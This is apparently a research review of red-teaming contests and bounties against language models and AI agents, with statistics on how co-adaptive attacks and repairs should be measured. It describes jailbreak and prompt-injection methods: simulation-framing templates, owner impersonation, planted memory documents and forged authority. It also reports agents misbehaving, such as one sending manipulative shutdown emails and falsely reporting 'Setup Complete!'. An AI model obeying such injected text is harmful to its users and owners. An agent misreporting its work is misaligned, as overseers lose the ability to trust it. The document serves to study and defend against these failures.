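| HackerOne and Hack The Box, 2025 | 10 days | 217 active | 2,116 launches | 1,772 | Set challenges |
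| Gray Swan, reported in 2026 | 3 weeks | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | New tasks in waves |

The SaTML contest used an earlier generation of models, but its design is still instructive. Teams first wrote defences to stop GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 from revealing a six-character secret, then attacked one another's defences. The organisers checked that each defence left the model useful for other tasks, and accepted 44 of 72. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers broke all 44 at least once.

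The best defences used decoys, which were false secrets for the model to reveal. Attackers noticed that the same strings kept appearing, extracted them one by one and told the model to ignore them. Some also worked out how a defence altered its output, then used those alterations to check a guess without making a scored attempt. Two of the three teams with winning defences also had winning attacks, perhaps because many teams had thought of similar defences.

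Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that filters are hard to get right, because an attacker can keep trying while the defender can't update the filter constantly. But the rules of their contest didn't allow any updates. The rules also discouraged teams from sharing what they learned, because a defence lost 15% of its remaining value each time another team broke it.

Later contests offered more money and used stronger models. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), its report on the event, covers 22 models and 44 tasks, such as getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. Participants broke every model on every kind of task. The report gives an average success rate of 12.7%, averaged over user sessions. The rate per attempt was 3.4%, or 62,000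 successes in 1.8 million attempts.

Adding a model late in the contest can also distort its ranking. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late, after attackers had spent weeks practising on other models, and they warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

In a later Gray Swan contest, participants hid instructions in emails, files or web pages that an agent would read. They had to get the agent to do something harmful and not reveal it in its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

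The share of attempts that succeeded stayed roughly constant during the contest. Attackers may have neither improved nor run out of ideas. Or they may have improved while their targets got harder, because participants could switch to a harder model or task after beating an easy one, and the organisers added new tasks partway through.

For a few models, successes came faster once someone found an attack that worked widely. With small changes, one template that told the agent it was inside a simulation worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and nine of the 13 models. One participant submitted all 63 successful versions. Finding such a template may matter much more than another few weeks of ordinary attempts.

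Attacks that beat strong models also worked well on weaker ones. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the selected attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. An organiser who tested a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones would greatly underestimate the risk.

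Extra time helps less if most people get stuck at the same point. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. About 98% of active players solved the first challenge and 34% solved the last, which required several steps to get past its access controls. The 98% is high partly because only players who solved at least one challenge counted as active. All 124 teams that solved ten or more challenges tried the last one, but 51 of them hadn't solved it before the contest ended.

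### A bounty with a higher standard

Anthropic's bounty seems to contradict the other results, because the defence held. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which separate models check users' questions and Claude's answers. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to nearly any harmful question in a domain. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the prize was up to $15,000.

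Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the model, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to an unrestricted model's.

This was much harder than beating one defence on one office task, but participants still extracted some harmful information. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then opened an updated system to the public for a week in February 2025, and one participant found a universal jailbreak. The private bounty was therefore good evidence that such a jailbreak was hard to find, but not that none existed.

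One report in the private bounty at first looked like a complete success, but it resulted from a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error. People who attack a whole product can also find mistakes in how its parts work together.

The attackers' effort is also difficult to count. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later version of the system, counts queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. The cutoff is meant to exclude people who may have used the bounty's access to Claude for something else.

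### When the operator gets a turn

The LLMail-Inject contest gave the defenders time to make repairs. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a first phase from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 and a second from 13 March to 17 April. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send an unauthorised message. They knew which defences were in use and learned which parts of each attack had worked, but they couldn't see the assistant's replies.

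Between the phases, the organisers updated one detector, rewrote the instructions for another and strengthened the assistant's instructions. They also added a blocklist that caught old attacks and close paraphrases, so attackers had to find something new.

The second phase had fewer successful attacks, but that doesn't show that the repairs worked, because it also had only about a quarter as many submissions, 218 new participants and a different mix of challenges. A better comparison would have kept some of the old defences running in the second phase and assigned attackers at random to old and new versions.

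Even so, LLMail-Inject is closer to a co-adaptive contest than most of the others. Tensor Trust is closer still, since its players could change their defences at any time. In LLMail-Inject the defences changed in fewer but larger steps, and the organisers had a gap of more than five weeks to study the record. Tensor Trust resembles a user adjusting instructions after every incident, while LLMail-Inject resembles a company preparing its next release.

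Gray Swan's repeated contests may now form a slower version of the same process. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held its prompt-injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026 and has launched a three-week bounty against commercial agents. Dziemian and colleagues share the attacks on each developer's models with that developer, who can use them to improve the next version. Attackers can also return and use what they learned last time. But the organisers write new tasks for each contest, so a lower attack success rate could mean better models or harder tasks.

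### Running the attack again after every repair

A public contest takes too long to repeat after every small change to a defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the attacker's part, so a developer can produce new attacks against whatever defence is in place. It starts by testing known attacks on the protected agent. A language model then reads the five best attempts, guesses what kind of defence is blocking them and writes a new attack. AutoDojo tries this attack on several user requests and counts the successes. It repeats the process six times.

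The attacker receives only the success rate of each attempt, not the agent's reasoning or the name of the defence. On GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. With another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% for fixed attacks to 33.4% for AutoDojo's.

These figures depend heavily on the model and the attacker's budget. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, AutoDojo got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their search could make up to 800 queries, whereas AutoDojo writes six new attacks. The models and tasks also differed, so the budget can't explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who ran only the smaller test could easily think PIGuard was nearly safe.

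Ma and colleagues also compared AutoDojo with four other adaptive attackers, giving each the same number of trials on the target. AutoDojo succeeded in 28.0% of cases against PIGuard, compared with 18.1% for the best of the others. However, AutoDojo had a head start, because two of the other four methods supplied some of its opening attacks.

After each repair, a developer can run AutoDojo again and get attacks fitted to the new version. Ma and colleagues attacked only ten fixed defences, so their results don't show whether an operator who kept making repairs would eventually get ahead of the attacks.

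### Training the attacker and defender together

In another approach, the target learns throughout the contest. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacking and a defending model at the same time. The attacker rewrites a request without changing its meaning, and the defender answers. A third model compares pairs of results, and the attacker and defender both learn from its choices.

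Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. The defender must therefore learn to tell the two apart, and can't win by refusing everything. If the attacker were rewarded for any bad answer, it could succeed by making the defender write nonsense.

They then tested the defender against three attack methods not used in its training. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite requests, while GCG uses the target's internal numbers to build strings of text that often look meaningless.

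| Attacker | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% → 7.2% | 42.5% → 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% → 10.0% | 49.0% → 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% → 25.3% | 42.8% → 24.4% |

The robustness carried over to new attackers, but less so to GCG, whose attacks look least like those in training. The Llama defender also remained weak against a set of well-known jailbreaks, which succeeded 42.0% of the time, down from 49.3%. The share of harmless requests resembling attacks that it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, so part of its safety came from refusing too much.

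Comparing defenders trained against learning and fixed attackers shows how much the attacker's learning contributed. On one collection of jailbreaks, 8.5% succeeded against the Qwen defender trained with a learning attacker, compared with 16.6% against the one trained with a fixed attacker. On another benchmark, the rates were almost the same, at 4.7% and 5.1%. Changing how the judge compared answers had a larger effect than fixing the attacker, so the attacker's learning was only one reason for the good results.

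The attacks in the table were ready-made methods with their usual settings, and nobody had adapted them to this defence. Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on such tests. In the Go experiments, a target that had trained through nine rounds of attacks still often lost to the next attacker. Paulus and colleagues would need to run a similar test, freezing their defender and training a new attacker against it, to show that the defender stays robust under sustained attack.

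### Does the attacker always move last?

The title of Nasr and colleagues' paper refers to the order in which the two sides act. A developer has to release a defence before anyone can attack it, and the attacker can then study it for as long as it stays unchanged. The attacker also needs to succeed only once.

The operator can respond by repairing the system, as the organisers of LLMail-Inject did, and may stay ahead of the attacker if repairs need far fewer resources than new attacks, as they did for KataGo. But a repair can't undo some harms, such as sending a secret file to a stranger.

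An operator can also limit what an AI agent may do, so that deceiving it does no harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The agent plans its steps before reading the page, and the surrounding software allows only those steps. If the page contains an instruction to send an email, the software blocks the email however the instruction is worded, even if the attacker moves last.

Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their tests because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen tasks. They add that these defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Their results against 12 other defences are strong evidence against relying on detection or training, but they don't show that every defence would fail.

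AutoDojo tested this approach. Progent and DRIFT, which restrict an agent's actions to those its task requires, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of request. So did ROPE, which checks where the information behind a sensitive action came from. Ma and several colleagues worked on both AutoDojo and ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. Part of DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, and AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on three models, though only to between 1.5% and 9.0%.

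The defences also make models less useful. Without any attack, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL, which also tracks where information comes from, was the most effective defence overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

How well restrictions protect an agent depends largely on how precisely the user describes the task. If someone asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, it has to get the amount and recipient from that file. Allowing the agent only to make payments won't help if an attacker has changed the recipient. The operator could require the user to confirm the recipient, though this would be less convenient. If someone asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, almost any harmful action could look like part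 of the job. Some of the restricted agents avoid this danger because they can only read, but that also stops them from doing the tasks on the list.

Limits on actions also can't stop a chatbot from giving dangerous information, because the harm comes from the answer itself. To prevent such answers, the operator still depends on the model's training, on detectors such as Anthropic's classifiers, and on finding new jailbreaks quickly.

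## Which weaknesses appear only through repeated interaction?

An attacker who makes many attempts may succeed because one of them happens to work or because earlier failures showed what to change. Testers need to know which, because if chance alone is enough, they can send thousands of prepared attacks in an afternoon instead of running a contest for weeks.

### More attempts or better attempts?

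The best evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, whose attackers almost never succeeded on the first attempt but succeeded much more often when allowed 15. Their saved records also show how many successes a shorter test would have found.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | New successes per round since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 3 |
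| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 16 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 6.5 |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 7.4 |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 4.6 |

The percentages cover 315 battles per target, and the last column adds up all three targets. The number of new successes rose from 3 in the first round to an average of 16 per round in the next two. If earlier attempts made no difference, it would have stayed level or fallen, because a battle ends at the first success and the easiest ones end soonest. The attackers evidently used the first reply to improve their later attempts.

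The control experiment described earlier also supports this, since only attackers that could see their own history won any battles. With that history, Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 of 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. Returning to a target therefore helps some attackers much more than others, and a contest whose attackers learn badly may find little more than a one-shot test would.

Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had repaired. The attacker won none of the 36 battles without a history, but that result is compatible with a true win rate of almost 10%, so luck may still play some part.

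Many of the benchmark's results are uncertain because most combinations of attacker, target and scenario had only five battles. An attacker that fails all five could still have a true success rate of 43%. Jain and colleagues retested some of the largest differences with more battles, and the differences remained. In a scenario where a coding assistant has to protect a previous user's password, attackers won 9 of 15 battles against Opus, then 30 of 60 and 38 of 60 in two follow-ups.

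*Co-RedTeam* (2026) offers separate evidence that attackers learn. It tested AI agents that look for software vulnerabilities and try to exploit them. A fixed set of security notes improved the agents' early results, but agents with fixed notes or no notes soon stopped improving. Agents that kept adding notes from their own attempts continued to improve, even if they started with none.

### Small biases

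Some weaknesses take many trials to demonstrate even when the attacker knows what to do. The biased rock-paper-scissors program is one example, and rare failures of language models are another. If a model mishandles one request in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

People are slow to notice small biases in an opponent's play. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) reviews experiments in which people repeatedly played a two-choice game against a program. In one, the program used a fixed 60/40 mix for 200 rounds. People chose the best reply slightly more than half the time at first and about three quarters of the time by the end. In an earlier experiment by Shachat and Swarthout, where perfect play meant choosing one option two thirds of the time,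 people exploited the program only when it was off by more than 15%.

Learning programs detected smaller deviations than people did, but changed their play too little to benefit from them. To find small biases, an organiser should therefore analyse the records statistically and not rely on the attackers' scores.

A one-shot test can find this kind of weakness if the target doesn't change and the tester can run enough trials. No trial needs the result of an earlier one, so the tester can run them all at once.

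### Flaws that attackers find by probing

Other flaws can be exploited in a single attempt but take a long time to find. The poker professionals tried many bet sizes to find the ones that Libratus handled badly, and the search program that Nasr and colleagues used rewrote its attacks based on how close earlier ones had come to succeeding. In both cases, the useful information came from attempts that had little or no success.

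The password scenario shows how little an attacker may need. In the second round of one battle, the attacker asked Opus for help testing a program that reads database addresses. Opus replied that it couldn't share another user's password, but then used the real password as its example when explaining how to write special characters in such an address. Anyone who knows about this weakness can add the same request to a list of standard checks.

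Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In 2017 OpenAI built a program for a one-against-one version and let visitors to a tournament play over 1,000 games against it, trying to win "by any means possible". OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) sorts the successful tricks into three types. In the strangest, the player lured a growing crowd of the game's minor characters into chasing him around the map until the program's tower fell without a proper fight. One of the world's top players had just called the program unbeatable. Like the Go professionals who practised with KataGo, he had been playing good moves, which do not include this trick.

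Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a similar search on newer targets in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six AI agents, running on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. The study reports individual cases and doesn't estimate how often each failure occurs.

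One researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for information about other people, and Ash refused to cooperate any further. The researcher then took the owner's display name on Discord, the chat platform. Ash noticed that the underlying account had not changed and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash had no access to the earlier exchange. It treated the researcher as its owner and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request.

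Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one of them found this route. If the two weeks had ended earlier, the study might have listed impersonation among the attacks Ash resisted. A tester who knows the route can try it on another agent in one short conversation.

### Failures that need a long set-up

The ring exploit in Go takes many moves to prepare, and the attacker gains nothing until the capture. Some attacks on language models also seem to need long preparation, although it is often unclear whether the preparation helped the attack succeed.

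In the Project Vend experiment, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop, taking requests by chat, ordering stock and setting prices. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) explains that the company's staff spent months trying to trick Claude. When they began to lose interest, Anthropic handed the shop to journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*.

Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, republished by To Vima, covers the next three weeks. The agent kept to its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it, so Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. The agent finally announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another journalist then cited a made-up company rule and told the agent to stop charging, and it cut every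 price to zero. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

Long may have sent 140 messages because she was searching for a story that worked, in which case her last few messages might have been enough by themselves. Or the length of the conversation may have changed how the model responded. Anthropic and Andon Labs, the start-up that built the shop's software, lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that the model had so much text to process that it lost track of its goals and rules.

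Someone could test this by sending Long's final messages to one fresh copy of the agent and the whole conversation to another. If only the whole conversation worked, the earlier messages were necessary. Neither account mentions such a test.

Earlier exchanges mattered more clearly in a case that Shapira and colleagues describe. The AI agent Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of them complained and dismissed each remedy Ash offered as inadequate. Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory, showed what it had deleted, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the complaint. But it refused to delete its entire memory file, and when its owner told it to stay, it agreed immediately.

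An attacker couldn't have used this method on the first day, because Ash hadn't yet done anything wrong. Shapira and colleagues think the pressure worked because Ash had actually made a mistake. They contrast this with a case in which two other agents rejected a false claim that someone had stolen their owner's accounts. The comparison is suggestive, but those agents ran on a different model and faced a different kind of request.

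### Weaknesses that come back after a repair

In each round of repair described earlier, KataGo learned to stop the known ring attacks and then lost to new ones. The shop had a similar problem even when nobody was looking for a way around the repair.

According to Anthropic's first *Project Vend* report (2025), staff talked the agent into giving them many discount codes and some free items. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

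For the second phase, Anthropic used a newer model and better tools, and added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item. The executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that this agent ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. A test that counted only discounts would have greatly overstated the improvement.

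The figures may also overstate how well the repair worked. Anthropic says it helped that staff had grown tired of asking for discounts, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. These included a false claim that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The agent accepted this without evidence and ended up announcing that an employee had won the job.

After a week with the old version, the journalists also received the improved one, which refused price cuts for a while. Then Long came back with forged documents, including board minutes that suspended the executive's authority and all profit-making. Both agents accepted the documents and everything was free again, as it had been after a made-up rule in the first week.

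This is weak evidence about repairs that target manipulation, because Anthropic had deliberately added no new defences against it. The model also had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude.

OpenAI's 2017 program shows the same pattern within a few days. On the Monday of the tournament, a professional beat it by buying an item unusually early. OpenAI added that purchase to the program's training. Visitors later found three tricks, one of which relied on a different unusual purchase that made the player faster than the program at the start of the game. OpenAI expected to fix this in much the same way. Each such fix covers one purchase, so an attacker can choose another.

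Some repairs hold up against new attacks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the target's instructions that told it to distrust later additions contradicting the main text. They ran six scenarios with and without the paragraph, and the attacker wrote new attacks each time. Overall, the attacker's successes fell from 110 to 70 of 270 battles.

The benefit was very uneven. When the attacker tried to get a paper accepted with forged review scores, successes fell from 13 of 45 to none. In the password scenario, successes stayed at 18 of 45, which makes sense because that attack doesn't depend on contradicting anything. The attacker had only 15 attempts per battle and started each battle from scratch. An attacker who studied the new paragraph for a week might still find a way to present forged scores as part of the main text.

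An operator can't learn from a test of the original system whether a future repair will protect against related attacks. The operator has to make the repair and let someone attack the repaired system.

### Faults in memory and learning

Remembering earlier attempts can protect a target. Jain and colleagues normally gave the target a blank conversation for each attempt, which is realistic for a chatbot when the user can open a new chat. Because many products now remember earlier conversations, the researchers also tested targets that kept a record of previous attempts. They varied the attacker's instructions as well, and ran 54 battles in each setup.

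| Attacker's instructions assume | Target forgets | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| A target that forgets | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| A target that remembers | 3.7% | 14.8% |

Nearly all of the fall in the success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% came from one scenario, in which the attacker alters a meeting transcript to get an account number into a list of tasks. Successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18 in that scenario, but only from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36 in the other two combined.

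The 14.8% is probably not the best estimate for a target with memory, even though it comes from an attacker whose instructions correctly assumed that the target would remember. Attackers with the other instructions did twice as well against the same target. The instructions written for a target with memory were probably worse, and a better set might push the rate above 31.5%.

An attacker can also exploit the way a target learns. One simple learning program counts its opponent's past choices and plays whatever would do best against their average. An opponent who keeps the same count can often work out the program's next move. Shachat and Swarthout cite a 1967 experiment in which people earned substantially more against such a program than they could have earned against perfect play. They earned even more when the program counted only the last five rounds. This weakness doesn't exist in the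 first round, when the program has no history to learn from.

Agents with written memory have a more direct problem, because an attacker may be able to plant something in that memory. In *Agents of Chaos*, one researcher suggested that he and the agent Ash write a constitution for their Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added special days on which Ash should behave in particular ways.

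On "Agents' Security Test Day", for instance, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher told Ash to check what day it was, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and when he asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed real people from the server.

The attack needs at least two sessions. When Ash saved the link, the document contained nothing harmful, so a test that ended there would have found nothing wrong. A later test on a fresh copy would also have missed the problem, because the copy wouldn't have had the link.

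An agent's memory can become faulty without an attacker. During the first phase of Project Vend, the shop agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of a supplier, then claimed for some hours to be a human who would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. The agent relied on those notes because it couldn't process the shop's full history at once. This false note happened to end the problem, but a false note about a price or a debt could just as easily have led to new errors.

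Harm can also build up from individually harmless messages. A researcher asked two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* to remember all their conversations with her. The agents kept files that grew with every exchange, without telling their owner. She then sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after ten.

In another case, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. The exchange was inexpensive, using about 60,000 tokens, but it lasted at least nine days and neither agent had a reason to stop.

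Operators can catch some of these problems without waiting nine days. When a researcher asked Ash to watch a file, Ash started two background programs with no condition for ending, then reported "Setup Complete!" A tester who read only the reply would have recorded a success, but checking what was still running on the machine would have revealed the fault at once.

### When attackers share what they find

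Sharing an exploit makes the weakness more dangerous, even though the target is no weaker than before, because people who couldn't have found the exploit can now use it. Tensor Trust players succeeded more often with attacks received from others, and Go players soon repeated the ring exploit against other programs.

OpenAI's next Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, played in full teams of five. In April 2019 OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, saying it didn't know how far clever strategies could exploit the program. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. The program won 99.4% of them, including games the humans abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

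Players worked together to list the weaknesses of OpenAI's Dota 2 bot. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that nobody found an easy exploit like those that work on ordinary game programs, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The results support him, because many more teams should have won several games if a reliable trick had spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games, which leaves 32 wins for the other 28 winning teams. The team with ten wins may have found a weakness, but neither report describes how it played.

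The players may have improved, though the evidence is weak. GamesBeat reports that the first human win took 459 games. At the overall rate of about one win in 173 games, the first win would take at least that long about 7% of the time by chance.

The event was better at finding obvious exploits than subtle ones. The average team played just over two games, so few teams returned often enough to develop an idea. KataGo also looked safe after professionals had used it for three years, until a search using thousands of GPU-days found a way to beat it.

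Attackers with different habits may find different flaws, so combining them helps even if they exchange no information. Jain and colleagues report that pooling three attacking models yielded 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs, but this is weak evidence that the models found different flaws. They counted two inputs as the same only if the wording was identical, and no two successful inputs against the same target had identical wording. The count of distinct inputs is therefore just the number of wins, and pooling three models tripled the number of battles.

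Results from single scenarios are more informative than overall totals. Opus was the best attacker overall, with 53 wins in 315 battles, and GPT-5.4 was the worst, with 17. In one scenario, the attacker claims the authority of a game master to get a merchant in the game to give goods away. Opus won none of its 15 battles there, and GPT-5.4 won 8. An organiser who kept only the strongest overall attacker would have missed this weakness.

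The software around an attacking model also affects how often its attacks succeed. Jain and colleagues held an open competition in which every entrant had to use the same model, gpt-oss-20b. Success rates still differed by 23 percentage points between the best and worst attackers.

Targets can share information too. Ash sent another agent the link to its compromised constitution without being asked, so one planted document could have influenced several agents. In another case, sharing helped the defence. A researcher asked two agents to move a file, and one complied while the other refused. When the agents later discussed the request, the one that had refused described it as part of a pattern, and the other said it would stop complying. Both agents might have been harder to fool the next day, but Shapira and colleagues don't report whether the new policy lasted.

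### What a single attempt can show afterwards

Once a long contest has found a weakness, a tester may be able to reproduce it quickly. Jain and colleagues took the attacks from 62 successful battles and replayed them unchanged, sending each message to a fresh copy of the target. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, so one failed replay doesn't prove that the weakness is gone.

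Replays succeeded much less often against other models, at 11.8%, and the rate depended on the direction of transfer. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Old attacks are therefore mainly useful for testing the system they originally beat.

| Weakness | What it takes to find it | Can one attempt show it afterwards? |
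|---|---|---|
| Small bias | Many trials, but no learning | No |
| Flaw found by probing | Information from failed attempts | Yes |
| Failure after a long set-up | Usually a long conversation or game | Yes, if the attempt includes the set-up |
| Variant that gets past a repair | A repair, then new attacks | Yes, but only that variant |
| Planted memory | At least two sessions | Only if the tester plants the memory first |
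| Fault in the target's learning | A target with some history | Only if the tester supplies the history |
| Slow accumulation | Enough time or messages | No |
| Exploit that spreads | Several attackers in contact | The exploit can be shown, but not its spread |

Most of the dramatic failures in this section are in the rows marked "yes". People found them through repeated interaction, but the weaknesses were there from the first day. For these weaknesses, a long contest helps testers write better short tests.

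The weaknesses that exist only over time are those that depend on what the target has stored, learned or accumulated, and an operator's tendency to make repairs that are too narrow. Detecting small biases takes many trials but not many sessions, at least while the target stays the same.

Testers can shorten some of this work by starting an agent with a prepared memory, for example one that already contains a link to a document the attacker controls. That would show whether the agent obeys the document, but not whether an attacker could have persuaded it to save the link. Ash's attacker needed a separate conversation and a plausible story about a constitution to do that.

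## How can results be measured when both sides change?

An error bar on a test score usually rests on the assumptions that every trial has the same chance of success and that the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption holds in a co-adaptive contest, because attackers choose each attack based on the result of the last one, and the operator may repair the target in between.

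### What an error bar assumes

If trials are independent, the standard error of their average is the standard deviation of a single result divided by the square root of the number of trials. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. The success rate is 10%, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points.

Now suppose the attempts came from ten sessions of 100, and attempts within a session tend to have similar results, because attackers repeat an idea that works and waste hours on one that doesn't. A correlation of only 0.05 between attempts in the same session multiplies the variance by 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The standard error is then 2.3 points, and the 1,000 attempts give about as much precision as 168 independent ones.

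When the success rate changes between sessions, an overall average can be misleading. If 2% of attempts succeeded in the first session and 18% in the last, the 10% average describes neither the original target nor the final one. Collecting more attempts would not solve this, because it would only make the average more precise.

### How much of the poker scores was luck?

Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002 for Libratus's win of 147 mbb/hand, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if neither side had an edge. That puts the result about 3.7 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was about 40 mbb/hand. Multiplying by the square root of the number of hands, 120,000, gives a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds for a single hand, almost a hundred times Libratus's average edge.

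The same spread gives a rough standard error for other parts of the two matches.

| Result | Hands | Program's average, mbb/hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, whole match | 120,000 | +147 | 40 |
| Libratus, first nine days | 49,240 | +93 | 62 |
| Libratus, remaining days | 70,760 | +184 | 52 |
| Libratus, a single day | 6,000 | varies | 180 |
| Claudico, whole match | 80,000 | −92 | 49 |

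Claudico's loss was 1.9 standard errors, which fits the university's verdict of a statistical tie.

The daily scores can't show whether Libratus improved. The difference between two days has a standard error of about 250 mbb/hand, so one day would have to beat another by about 500 to reach two standard errors. Fitting a straight line through all 20 days helps, but the total rise would still have to be about 260 mbb/hand. The rise from the first nine days to the remaining 11 was 91 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 81.

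Brown and Sandholm give their p-value on the assumption that the hands are independent and identically distributed, but they add in a note that both sides adapted during the match. They write that treating the hands as independent is "not entirely inappropriate", but their reasoning makes sense only if they meant "not entirely appropriate". They offer the figures as a rough guide to how much luck the game involves.

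The figures are reasonable for that purpose. Each hand starts with a new deal, so the luck of the cards doesn't carry over from one hand to the next even when both sides adapt, and 40 mbb/hand is a fair estimate of how far the cards could have moved the final score. But that estimate leaves out the players' luck in finding weaknesses. In a second match, they might have found a serious weakness on the second day, or never found one. Since all four players shared their notes, the 120,000 hands amount to a single trial of whether a team like theirs can find a way to beat Libratus.

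### Removing some of the luck

The organisers reduced the luck of the cards in two ways. The first was duplicate scoring, used in both matches. They put the four professionals into two pairs and dealt each hand twice. The cards that one player held against Libratus went to Libratus when it faced that player's partner, so a strong hand helped each side once. The partners had to sit in separate rooms so that neither could tell the other which cards were coming. According to Schmid, duplicate scoring helps only modestly, partly because two hands yield one measurement.

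In the Libratus match, the organisers also averaged the result over the remaining cards when both sides had bet everything before the last card was dealt. Suppose the pot holds 40,000 chips, half from each side, and the human would win with a quarter of those cards. The human receives 10,000 chips, a loss of 10,000, whichever card comes next. Without averaging, the human would gain or lose 20,000 depending on that card.

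*AIVAT* (2016) describes a method that removes much more luck. The method uses an estimate of how much each position in a hand is worth to the program. If a position is worth 200 chips on average over all the cards that could come next, and the actual card raises this to 1,400, AIVAT subtracts the extra 1,200 as luck. A program that goes on to win 2,000 chips then scores 800. These corrections average zero over all possible cards, so poor estimates don't favour either side, although they remove less luck.

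AIVAT makes the same correction for the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. It also averages over the other cards the program could have held, because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way. Both steps require knowing the program's strategy, so AIVAT can't correct for a human's choices. Schmid compared the methods on a million hands that a simple program played against itself.

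| Method | Spread, relative to the raw score | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 100% | 100% |
| Correct for the cards | 82% | 67% |
| Also average over the program's possible hands | 62% | 38% |
| Also correct for the program's own choices (AIVAT) | 31% | 10% |

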